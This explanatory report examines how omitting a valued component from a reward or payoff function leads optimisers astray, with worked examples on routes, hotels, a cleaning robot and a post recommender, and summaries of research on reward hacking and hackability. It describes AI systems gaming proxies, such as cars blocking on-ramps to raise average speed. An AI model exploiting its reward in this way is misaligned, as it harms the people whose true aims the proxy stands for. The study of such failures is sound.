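# Why leaving a small valuable component out of a payoff function can make optimisation dangerous

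## What does it mean to leave a component out of a payoff function?

A payoff function gives each possible result of a choice a number, with higher numbers for better results. Economists and decision theorists call it a utility function, and people who train AI systems call it a reward function or an objective. Choosing then becomes a search for the highest number, which a computer can carry out. The hard part is getting everything of value into the function. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, lists familiar shortfalls, such as measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. AI safety researchers study such shortfalls closely because the function is often all that connects a system's behaviour to what its designer wanted. The simplest shortfall is leaving something of value out of the function entirely.

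### A drive across town

A passenger asks a navigation program to plan her drive to a meeting and tells it to minimise travel time. She would also like to arrive rested, but she does not mention this and the program has no setting for it. For each of the three possible roads, the table gives the length of the drive and how much she values the state in which she would arrive, both in minutes. A rest value of 8 means that she would accept eight extra minutes on the road to arrive in that state rather than worn out.

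| Road | Minutes | Stated payoff (P) | Value of rest (V) | True payoff (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre | 40 | −40 | 2 | −38 |
| Ring road | 43 | −43 | 8 | −35 |
| Coast road | 60 | −60 | 10 | −50 |

Each row is an *outcome*, a possible result of the program's choice. The *option set* contains the outcomes available on the day, which may be fewer than those one can imagine. An *optimiser* is any process that searches the option set for the outcome with the highest stated payoff. Here the optimiser is the program, but it could also be a training procedure that selects among possible behaviours, or a university department that tries to maximise its publication count, as in one of Neth's examples.

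The *stated payoff* P is the function the optimiser works with, in this case minus the number of minutes. Much of the literature calls it a proxy. The *true payoff* T is the value of an outcome, counting everything that matters. The *omitted component* V is the part of the true payoff that is missing from the stated one, so in the simplest case T = P + V. T serves only as the standard for judging a choice, so nobody has to be able to write it down, and Neth presumes that it is too complicated for that.

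The program returns the road through the centre because its stated payoff, −40, is the highest. The ring road has the highest true payoff. *Regret* is the true payoff of the best available outcome minus the true payoff of the outcome the optimiser picked, here −35 minus −38, or three minutes. If road works close the ring road, the road through the centre has both a higher stated payoff and a higher true payoff than the coast road, so regret falls to zero even though the function still has no term for rest. Regret depends on the available outcomes as well as the payoff function, so the same omission can cause three minutes of regret one day and none the next.

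As Neth notes, decision theorists normally treat a utility function as unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying all its values by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change what it represents. Adding a constant leaves regret unchanged, but multiplying rescales it, so a regret of "three" means something only with a unit attached, such as minutes or dollars. P and V must share that unit before they can be added.

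A stated payoff can be a written prompt as well as a formula. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the same structure in the everyday use of AI agents. On this account, the true payoff is the user's intent, which includes the solutions she has already rejected and her reasons for rejecting them. Her prompt, the stated payoff, conveys only part of that intent, and the agent optimises the prompt.

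### Whose regret it is

Regret in this sense is a difference between two numbers rather than a feeling, and computing it requires the true payoff. The navigation program has only P. Measured by P, the centre was the best road and the shortfall is zero, so a more thorough search would return the same road. An optimiser that keeps its stated payoff finds no shortfall in its choice, however much that choice has harmed someone else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build this into their model of a human who works through a robot, where the robot has "no inherent connection to the human's utility function" beyond the function it receives. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the point with a genie. Without any malice, the genie looks for outcomes that score high on the wish as worded, and people later call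 the result an error.

The true payoff usually belongs to the party for whom the optimiser works, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the principal. The principal may be a user, a designer or a company. These parties can have different true payoffs, so whether an objective omits something depends on whose payoff it is compared with. If a taxi firm cares only about short trips, its true payoff is minus the number of minutes, and it has no regret about the drive through the centre, even though the passenger's regret is three minutes.

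An agent can also come to regret its own past choices if its payoff changes. Suppose the developers add a term for rest and then run the new function over the log of old trips. Monday's drive now falls three minutes short by the program's own standard. People do something similar when they aim for a daily step count for years and then ask how healthy they have become. In both cases the correction comes from outside the old function, which contained no information about what it left out.

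Leaving out a component can cause harm without any malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains in its account of accidents that a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce what its designers sought to avoid. The paper counts an omitted constraint as one possible defect in a specification, and distinguishes such defects from failures to learn the intended behaviour and from poor execution. For example, a navigation program with a correct term for rest might still send the passenger through the centre because its traffic data were out of date. That would be a failure of execution, and adding a term to the payoff function would not fix it.

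### Valuable and vital

Rest is *valuable but not vital* to the passenger, meaning that she wants it but would give it up for a large enough gain elsewhere. In the table, the extra rest she would get on the coast road is worth two minutes to her, but that road takes seventeen minutes longer than the ring road, so she prefers the ring road. Adding V to P suits a component like this, because a low V lowers the total by a limited amount and a higher P can make up for it.

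A *vital* component is one without which the rest has little or no value. For example, a courier might carry vaccine that spoils when it gets warm. The stated payoff, P, is the number of doses delivered, and the omitted component, V, is the fraction of them still fit for use. The true payoff is the product T = P × V. If V is zero, the true payoff is zero however many doses the courier delivers.

The same good can be valuable at some amounts and vital at others. A second helping at dinner is pleasant and easily traded away, but having no food at all is fatal. Whether a component counts as vital may depend on how much of it an outcome leaves, and people who have only seen it vary slightly may think it minor. Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that human value is fragile, so that losing one part could mean losing nearly all the rest. Whether he is right depends on how many components are like this.

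### Omission, wrong weight and correlated measure

A stated payoff can differ from the true one in ways other than omission. Neth separates three cases, and the navigation program can illustrate all of them.

A payoff function omits a component when the true payoff depends on several features of the world but the stated payoff depends on only some of them. Neth calls this a subset proxy. In the program's case, the stated payoff includes minutes but not rest.

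A payoff function with a wrong weight includes every feature but misstates their relative importance. Suppose the program maximises minus the minutes plus w times the value of rest, where the passenger's own weight would be 1. The ring road offers 6 more units of rest than the centre and takes 3 minutes longer, so the program picks it whenever w is above one half. If the designer sets w at 0.6, the weight is badly wrong but the program still picks the route the passenger would choose. At 0.4, it goes through the centre. Omitting rest is mathematically the limiting case in which w is zero, but it differs in practice. With any positive weight, the program gives up rest only when the minutes saved exceed w times the rest lost, whereas with a weight of zero it will give up any amount of rest to save any amount of time.

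The stated payoff can include a correlated measure in place of the missing component. Suppose the designer cannot measure rest, but notices that journeys with few junctions tend to be restful, and has the program count junctions. The count reflects rest only while the two remain correlated. It would be misleading on a jammed motorway, which has few junctions but is stressful.

P omits a component of T when the difference between them, V = T − P, depends on a feature that P does not take as input. A difference alone does not show an omission, because one can always subtract P from T. If V depends only on features already in P, the fault lies in the weights or in how the formula combines the features.

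Designers can make these errors at separate stages. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a procedure for people without expert training, using examples from driving. The user first lists objectives and asks why each one matters, which traces "avoid traffic" to minimising time and "drive smoothly" to minimising the passenger's discomfort. The user then looks for variables that can measure these aims, selects some of them as terms, and finally fits the weights by stating preferences between pairs of imagined trips. If a component is lost during the listing or the selection, there is no term for it to weight in the last step. Discomfort also shows how similar the situations that lead to an omission and to a correlated measure can be. Nobody can measure discomfort directly, so Shi and Knox use a passenger satisfaction score instead, and a designer without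 such a score might simply leave discomfort out.

Under their method of selection, a variable counts as covered if the designer has selected it or if every one of its direct causes is covered. If rest depended entirely on the length of the drive and the density of traffic, a function that included both would need no separate term for rest, though the weights on those two causes would have to account for its value. A component that the formula doesn't name is therefore omitted only if it can vary while everything in the formula stays the same.

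*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies faulty rewards differently, as misweighting, ontological errors or errors of scope. Misweighting is the wrong weight described above. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of average commuting time. An error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. This report would call the traffic example an omission, because the stated payoff leaves out conditions on local streets. A reward for a simulated pandemic policy that leaves out political cost is also an omission in this sense, but Pan and colleagues class it as an ontological error. A result about "misspecified" rewards may therefore concern any of these faults, and the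 only way to tell which is to compare the formulas for the true and stated payoffs.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a test that covers all of them. A reward is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of the possible outputs. Under this test, an omission can be harmless. When the ring road is closed, the stated and true payoffs rank the two remaining roads in the same order. When all three roads are open, the stated payoff ranks the centre above the ring road, but the true payoff ranks the ring road above the centre, so the stated payoff is misspecified.

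### From Midas to Russell

In the version of the myth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell retell, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then starved because his food turned to gold too. They call his wish an incomplete representation of what he wanted. It included gold, which he valued, but left out food, which he needed to live.

The best-known modern statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital illustrates it with IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying this way weakens whatever connection lines of code had with productive work. The law is about measures, so it applies most directly to the correlated measure. Writers on AI commonly stretch it to cover omissions too, although a designer who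 forgets about rest has not chosen any measure of it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the effect of omitting variables from an objective in a reply on Edge.org to Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reprints the passage.

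Russell qualified his Edge.org comment with "often" and "may", and he did not specify the conditions under which the extreme values appear. In the later essay *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) extended the complaint to what he called the standard model of AI, in which people build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. He expected this model to become untenable in real applications because objectives are difficult to specify "completely and correctly". Omitting a component makes an objective incomplete, which is different from making it incorrect through a wrong weight or a poor stand-in. Neth quotes the Edge.org comment as the intuition behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later formal model of omitted attributes.

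## How can one outcome that lacks the component mislead the choice?

A traveller uses a booking program to find a hotel room. The program scores each hotel on comfort and price, in units of ten dollars, and this score is its stated payoff. She also values a quiet night at thirty dollars, or 3 units, but the score has no term for it. Hotels A, B and C are on side streets. Hotel D is next to a railway yard where trains run all night.

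| Hotel | Stated payoff (P) | Value of quiet (V) | True payoff (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The program books D because 11 is the highest stated payoff. The traveller would have done best at A, which has a true payoff of 13, so regret is 2, or twenty dollars. The program ranks the three quiet hotels correctly, and its only mistake is placing D above A and B, both of which she prefers to D. One misplaced outcome is enough to spoil the choice because an optimiser picks whichever outcome it ranks highest.

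### How much D has to gain

Suppose V equals c at every outcome except D, where it is zero. Let a be the highest stated payoff among the other outcomes, and let D's *stated gain* be g = P(D) − a. In the table, a is 10, c is 3 and g is 1.

The optimiser picks D if g > 0. The best of the other outcomes has a true payoff of a + c and D has a true payoff of a + g, so picking D is a mistake only if g < c. The omission therefore does harm exactly when 0 < g < c, and the regret is then (a + c) − (a + g) = c − g. In the next table, A, B and C stay the same and the stated payoff of D varies.

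| P(D) | Stated gain (g) | Program books | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | −0.1 | A | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | D | 2.9 |
| 11 | 1 | D | 2 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | D | 0.5 |
| 14 | 4 | D | 0 |

Regret jumps from zero to almost the full value of the component as soon as D has the highest stated payoff, then shrinks as the optimiser gains more by choosing D. If D's price falls by two dollars, its stated payoff rises from 9.9 to 10.1, and the traveller ends up twenty-nine dollars worse off than she could have been.

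In the last row, D is still noisy and the function still omits quiet, but booking D is right because the traveller gives up thirty dollars' worth of quiet for a gain of forty.

The rule also covers more complicated cases. If D keeps some of the component, say an amount d, replace c with c − d. If several outcomes lack the component entirely, let D be the one with the highest stated payoff. In all these cases regret stays below c, or equals it if the optimiser breaks a tie in favour of D. This limit depends on adding V to P, and it disappears when the component is vital.

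### Why tests on A, B and C reveal nothing

Suppose the developers test the program in a month when D is closed for repairs. For the remaining hotels, T = P + 3, and adding the same number to every outcome leaves the differences between them unchanged. A beats B by one unit on either payoff, so the program correctly books A every time. If the developers collected the traveller's own valuations, these would correlate perfectly with the stated payoff. The program would make the same choices if quiet were worth 0.3 or 300, so the developers cannot learn from them whether quiet matters, or how much.

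A reader's comment on the blog post *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example of how people come to overlook such a component. The true payoff is x + 2y, but y has been 10 for as long as anyone remembers, while x has varied between 1 and 4. Because nobody has experienced a change in y, people take x as their objective, although a unit of y is worth twice as much. They don't notice the mistake until y changes, which can happen when increasing x uses up resources that y needs.

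More tests of the same kind would not help. The article *context disaster* compares testing to drawing at random from a barrel. The draws give, at best, a statistical guarantee about later draws from the same barrel, though they may tell us something about a second barrel that resembles it. A, B and C resemble D in many ways, but they differ from it in the one respect that the function omits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures it will guide, because a positive correlation in some reference set of cases does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target. For the booking program, this means testing it on noisy hotels, which designers can plan to do only if someone has thought of noise.

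### Taking an option away

If a quiet and very comfortable hotel E is added, with P = 15, V = 3 and T = 18, the program books it. E also has the highest true payoff, so regret is zero. If the traveller's employer then caps room rates at a level that rules out E, the program books D instead and regret returns to 2. Losing an option brings regret back here, whereas closing the ring road removed the passenger's regret in the driving example.

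The program wrongly ranked D above A even while E was available, but this did not affect its choice because it ranked E above both. An auditor who checked only the bookings would have found them all correct. She would have found the error if she had removed E and run the program again.

Five hotels can form 31 different option sets of one or more hotels. The stated payoff leads to a wrong choice in six of them. Each of those six lacks E and contains D along with A or B, either of which the traveller would prefer to D. So a payoff function that picks the right outcome from a full set can still pick the wrong one from part of that set.

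People often restrict an optimiser's options as a precaution, and this can help. Removing D, for example, would fix the booking program completely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general result for finite sets of policies and outcomes. Under certain conditions, however little information about the true reward a designer can convey, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It shows only that a suitable proxy and constraint exist, so it does not guarantee that an arbitrary restriction, such as the employer's limit on room rates, will help.

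### Bad luck or a systematic pull

So far D has had the highest stated payoff by assumption. To estimate how often an outcome without V would have the highest, suppose that k of n outcomes lack V, and that the stated payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, whether or not the outcome has V. Each outcome then has a 1/n chance of scoring highest, so the chance that the highest-scoring outcome lacks V is k/n. If one hotel in a hundred is noisy, the program books a noisy hotel one time in a hundred. Such a booking causes regret only if the stated gain is below c. The average regret is at most c × k/n, which for the traveller is thirty cents a booking.

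But the draws may not be alike. Rooms next to a railway yard tend to be cheap because guests avoid them, so the lack of quiet raises the stated payoff. Suppose each hotel's stated payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and noisy hotels then get a bonus of 1 for their lower price. The table shows the chance that a noisy hotel has the highest stated payoff.

| Hotels | Noisy hotels | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
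|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | about 66% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | over 99.9% |

No quiet hotel can score above 10, but each noisy one has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. With a hundred noisy hotels in the search, at least one almost certainly will. The bonus is small compared with the value of quiet, so each of these bookings usually leaves the traveller two to three units worse off. A larger search makes the problem worse because it gives the program more chances to find a noisy hotel that no quiet one can outscore.

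The strength of the effect depends on the distribution of stated payoffs. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no upper limit, the same bonus still raises the chance, but only from 1% to about 2.7%, and a larger search does not change that. Omitting the component becomes a systematic danger, rather than occasional bad luck, when giving it up tends to raise the stated payoff.

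The main text of *All I know is Goodhart* shows how much depends on this direction. A factory wants true nails, but its stated payoff is the number of straight pieces of metal it produces. In this report's terms, V is the number of true nails minus the number of pieces. As a powerful optimiser takes over more of the world's metal production, the number of pieces rises and the number of true nails falls sharply. If the sign of V is reversed, the true payoff becomes P − V, which is twice the number of pieces minus the number of true nails. That would be an odd thing to want, but the same behaviour would raise it enormously. The stated payoff differs from the true one by the same amount in both cases, but optimising it does harm only in the first.

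This also shows why merely learning that its payoff function is incomplete does little to help an optimiser. If it assigns every possible V the same probability as its negative, the corrections cancel on average and it keeps maximising P. To choose differently, it needs some reason to expect that the missing part falls as P rises.

### Hackable and unhackable payoffs

The booking program ranks D above A, but the traveller ranks A above D. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) bases a general definition on such reversals. Two payoff functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of options, if they strictly rank two options in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and moving to an option with a higher stated payoff never lowers the true payoff. A tie under one function and a strict preference under the other do not count as a reversal.

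The options in their definition are policies. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, and its payoff is the total reward it earns on average. In their main example, the agent is a household robot, and its policy is a choice of which rooms to clean. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The table compares this reward with two incomplete ones, the first of which leaves out the kitchen and the second both the bedroom and the kitchen.

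| Rooms cleaned | True [1, 1, 1] | Stated [1, 1, 0] | Stated [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reward [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to the true one, because whenever it is higher in one row than in another, the true reward is at least as high in that row as in the other. The reward [1, 0, 0] is hackable, because it is higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values twice as much. If the battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, the robot will clean the attic.

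Unhackability means that the true payoff can't fall when the stated payoff rises, but the outcome with the highest stated payoff still may not have the highest true payoff. Under [1, 1, 0], the robot earns 2 whether it cleans all three rooms or only the attic and bedroom. It has no reason to clean the kitchen, and if it leaves the kitchen dirty, the owner's regret is 1. Adding even a small electricity cost, say 0.1 per room, would give skipping the kitchen the higher stated payoff.

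Hackability also does not guarantee regret. When all five hotels are available, the stated and true payoffs are hackable because of D and A, but the program still books the right hotel.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that a designer can safely leave details out of a robot's reward if all the omitted details together matter less than any one of those that remain. This works when the remaining rooms are worth the same, but it can fail when they are not. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.8, and the designer leaves out the kitchen, which matters less than either of the other rooms. The stated reward then ranks the bedroom alone, at 1.5, above the attic and kitchen together, at 1, although their true values are 1.5 and 1.8. This is the earlier condition 0 < g < c, where g is the gap of 0.5 between the bedroom and the attic, and c is the omitted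 0.8. The omitted component has to be small compared with the differences between options, which can be much smaller than the rewards themselves.

Wrong weights can have a similar effect. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], a robot that counts every room as 1 never reverses the owner's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner now prefers the kitchen, because the other two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

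Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation called *simplification*. One payoff function simplifies another if it turns some strict preferences into ties, keeps every existing tie and reverses no preference. The reward [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification, because the owner values a clean attic and a clean kitchen equally and the stated reward does not. If a house's rooms were instead worth 1, 2 and 4, leaving out the first would give a simplification. The true payoffs of the eight combinations of clean rooms run from 0 to 7, and the omission ties each pair that differs only in the first room, without changing any other preference.

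A designer cannot always limit an omission to the cases where it seems harmless. Suppose she decides that the attic doesn't matter once the other two rooms are clean. If the function is a sum of rewards for rooms, she can express this only by setting the attic's reward to zero. The robot then has no reason to clean the attic even when the other rooms are dirty.

### What chance does to an unhackable pair

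The robot in the table always cleans the same rooms, so it has only eight policies. A *stochastic* policy leaves some of its behaviour to chance, and its payoff is the average over the possible outcomes. Suppose the robot tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. This policy is worth 0.5 on both [1, 1, 0] and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 on the stated reward and 1 on the true one. The coin toss therefore scores higher than the kitchen on the stated reward but lower on the true one, so a pair of functions that was unhackable over eight fixed policies becomes hackable once the robot can use chance. If the chance of cleaning the attic were one in a thousand, the coin toss's stated gain of 0.5 over the kitchen would shrink to 0.001. Since the stated gain can be made as small as one likes while the kitchen stays worth 1 on the true reward, there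 is always a stochastic policy whose gain is too small to make up for losing the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if at least one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. A constant reward gives an agent no reason to prefer any policy, and a reward that ranks every policy correctly omits nothing that affects the choice. With any other omission, the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

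For two unhackable functions, neither of them constant, the argument uses lotteries between a policy that is best on both and one that is worst on both. For any third policy, some chance of the best policy makes the lottery exactly as good as the third policy on the true payoff, and some chance does the same on the stated payoff. If the two chances differ, a lottery with a chance halfway between them is better than the third policy on one function and worse on the other, which is a reversal. For the robot, the best policy is to clean everything and the worst is to clean nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen is as good as a one-in-three chance of a clean house on the true reward, but only as good as no chance on [1, 1, 0]. A one-in-six chance of a clean house is therefore worse than cleaning only the kitchen on the true reward (0.5 against 1) but better on the stated reward (1/3 against 0). To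 avoid all such reversals, the two chances must agree for every policy, and then the stated payoff is the true payoff up to a change of scale and an added constant.

This version of the argument assumes that the agent can randomise once, at the start, and stick to the result. Many learning systems instead randomise at every step. A robot in a corridor that tosses a coin once will walk to one end, whereas a robot that tosses a coin before each step will wander back and forth. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies that randomise at every step, using a different proof. The conclusion also holds for smaller sets of policies that contain some policy together with all slight variations in its probabilities. Reversals can therefore still occur among policies with nearly the highest stated payoff, and among policies that leave almost nothing to chance, because both sets are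 large enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem again from a more general one, which also covers agents that have the right payoff function but a faulty model of their environment.

Unhackable rewards are easier to find when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues show that for almost any finite list and any true reward, some non-constant reward is unhackable with respect to the true one but doesn't rank all the policies in the same way. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Every strict preference must become a tie before it reverses, so one can stop at the first tie, before any preference has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original theorem, which fails if there are only two policies. There is then only one comparison, and a second reward can only agree with it, tie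 it and so be constant, or reverse it. In the corrected theorem, each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and these points must not all lie on one line.

The theorem for finite lists shows that a safe incomplete reward exists, but it is little help to a designer who has forgotten something. The proof finds the safe reward by starting from the true reward, and a designer who knew the true reward would not need an incomplete one.

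### Is one reversal too strict a test?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair makes two functions hackable even if no optimiser would ever find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might be capable of some behaviour that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. That would count as a reversal, though the robot is very unlikely to discover it. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true payoffs differ by less than some tolerance.

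*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies a version of this idea to faulty models of the environment, where a reversal counts only if both gaps exceed the tolerance. That test may suit faulty models, but it would be a poor one for omissions. D beats A by 1 on the stated payoff and loses to it by 2 on the true one. With a tolerance of 1.5, this reversal would not count, even though the program books D and the traveller loses twenty dollars. An optimiser acts on small stated gains as readily as on large ones, and the small ones cost the traveller the most.

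*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the comparison of all pairs with a comparison to a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as the way people normally drive. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The paper applies this to the traffic case from Pan and colleagues, in which average speed stands in for commuting time. The two correlate under typical human driving, but an optimiser can raise the average speed by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps to a highway, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem can't be detected from the correlation under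 normal driving.

The hotels fit this definition. Let the base policy be a travel agent who picks A, B or C at random. Under this policy, the stated and true payoffs correlate perfectly, and the average true payoff is 12. The program books D, which is worth 11, so this is reward hacking. If D had a stated payoff of 12.5, the program would still book it and the traveller would still regret not staying at A, but she would be better off than with the travel agent. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that hacking, while Skalse and colleagues would still call the two payoff functions hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the newer definition as less strict. The newer definition is also closer to helping a designer decide whether to use the optimiser at all, which is usually the question, but the answer depends on how good the alternative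 was.

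## Why does an optimiser run down what its payoff does not mention?

The booking program that ignored noise could raise its score by giving up quiet because we assumed that hotels beside the railway yard were cheap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more general reason to expect such a trade-off. In their model, everything people value draws on the same limited resources, so an optimiser can always take resources from an attribute missing from its payoff and use them for one that the payoff includes.

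### A recommender on a budget

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, or *attributes*, each of which measures something the human cares about. Her true payoff and the cost of the state both rise whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each attribute has a lower bound, or floor. The robot's stated payoff depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the others are *unmentioned*. From some initial state, the robot moves the world through feasible states towards the highest stated payoff it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route.

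Their example is a system that ranks posts on an online platform. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their true payoff is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention and limited screen space by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the stated payoff.

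Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine the platform starting with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high. As an illustration, suppose that revenue and quality start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. The squares add up to 80, so the platform has some spare capacity. The table shows what happens as a system raises revenue and quality together and cuts diversity and well-being only when it has to.

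| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Stated payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses up the spare capacity, and the designers gain. The true payoff peaks at 20, the best the platform can do, when every attribute is at 5. The system continues past this point because the stated payoff can still rise. By the time revenue and quality reach 7, the true payoff has fallen back to its starting value of 16. The last step adds 0.14 to the stated payoff and takes 2 from diversity and well-being. Regret at the end is 5.9, and the designers are worse off than before they switched the system on.

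The trade gets worse because each attribute uses up an amount of the budget equal to its square, so adding another unit uses more of the budget when the attribute is already high. With every attribute at 5, a small rise in revenue requires an equal cut in diversity, but with revenue at 7 and diversity at 1, the same rise requires a cut seven times as large.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the true payoff that an attribute adds per unit of cost its *sensitivity*. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 1/4 and diversity 1/12, so the designers were right to want more revenue. The two sensitivities are equal when every attribute is at 5. After that, diversity is the better use of the budget, so the stated payoff becomes a bad guide even though nobody has changed it.

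Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, since any pair ends at 7.07 each with the other two at zero. The designers would have done better to include three attributes. If the stated payoff omits only well-being, the other three end at 5.77 each, for a true payoff of 17.3. This is 2.7 less than the best possible payoff but more than the 16 the designers started with.

### Why nothing is left over

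Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to any stated payoff that always rises with the attributes it includes. If the optimisation converges to a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

Suppose the recommender had settled with revenue and quality at 7 and diversity and well-being at 1. It could cut well-being from 1 to 0.9 without changing the stated payoff, which has no term for well-being. The cut would free 0.19 of the budget, enough to raise revenue from 7 to about 7.014. That would increase the stated payoff, so the original state can't have been the highest-scoring one. The same argument applies to any unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Raising any attribute uses more of the budget, so lowering this one frees some of it. Budget use also changes continuously, so the freed amount can cover a small enough increase in a mentioned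 attribute.

In the five-hotel example, the program could give up quiet only because the list happened to include Hotel D. Here, there is always a state with slightly less of the unmentioned attribute and slightly more of a mentioned one, until the unmentioned attribute reaches its minimum.

This proof doesn't use the true payoff. Whether well-being is worth a thousand times as much as revenue or nothing at all, the system would run it down to zero. So the theorem alone doesn't establish any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell comment that the result "may not even be suboptimal", since people may prefer to spend the resources elsewhere.

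Neth adds that the theorem concerns the long run and does not predict speed. In his example, a department that maximises its publication count does more research at first. Then time runs short, and it starts flooding journals with variations of the same paper, so its work becomes less significant and less original. Predicting whether this takes two years or twenty would require knowing how the department searches for ways to publish more.

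### How low the true payoff can go

The recommender's losses are limited because its attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a much stronger claim in their abstract, that under certain conditions optimising any incomplete payoff leads to "arbitrarily low overall utility". An example from Neth helps show what this requires. The true payoff is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The stated payoff is x alone. Neth sets the minimum for both x and y at zero, and the table shows what happens if the minimum for y is lower.

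| Floor for y | Final x | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.248 | 4.2 |
| −5 | 4.320 | −0.7 |
| −100 | 4.322 | −95.7 |

Lowering the floor on beauty from 0 to −100 lets the optimiser gain another 0.07 of happiness by reducing beauty by a hundred units. It does this because beauty has no weight in its payoff.

Theorem 2 generalises this to any level of true payoff, however low. If an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor, optimisation will push the true payoff to that level or below it. In the example, x never exceeds 4.33, so a floor of −55 for beauty is enough to bring the true payoff below −50. How low the floor must be depends on the level chosen. Where the floors are already fixed, as they are for the recommender, the true payoff may not be able to fall to a terrible level. It can become arbitrarily low only if an unmentioned attribute can keep getting worse and the true payoff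 keeps falling with it.

The theorem applies when the problem meets a condition called *compactness*. For every payoff level u, the set of states that are feasible (ignoring the floors) and have a true payoff of at least u must be compact, which for sets of this kind means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. Roughly, if the state moves far enough in any direction, it becomes infeasible or its true payoff falls below u. In the happiness and beauty example, neither attribute can exceed 4.33. If the total must be at least −50, neither can be below −54.33, so all the acceptable states fit inside a square.

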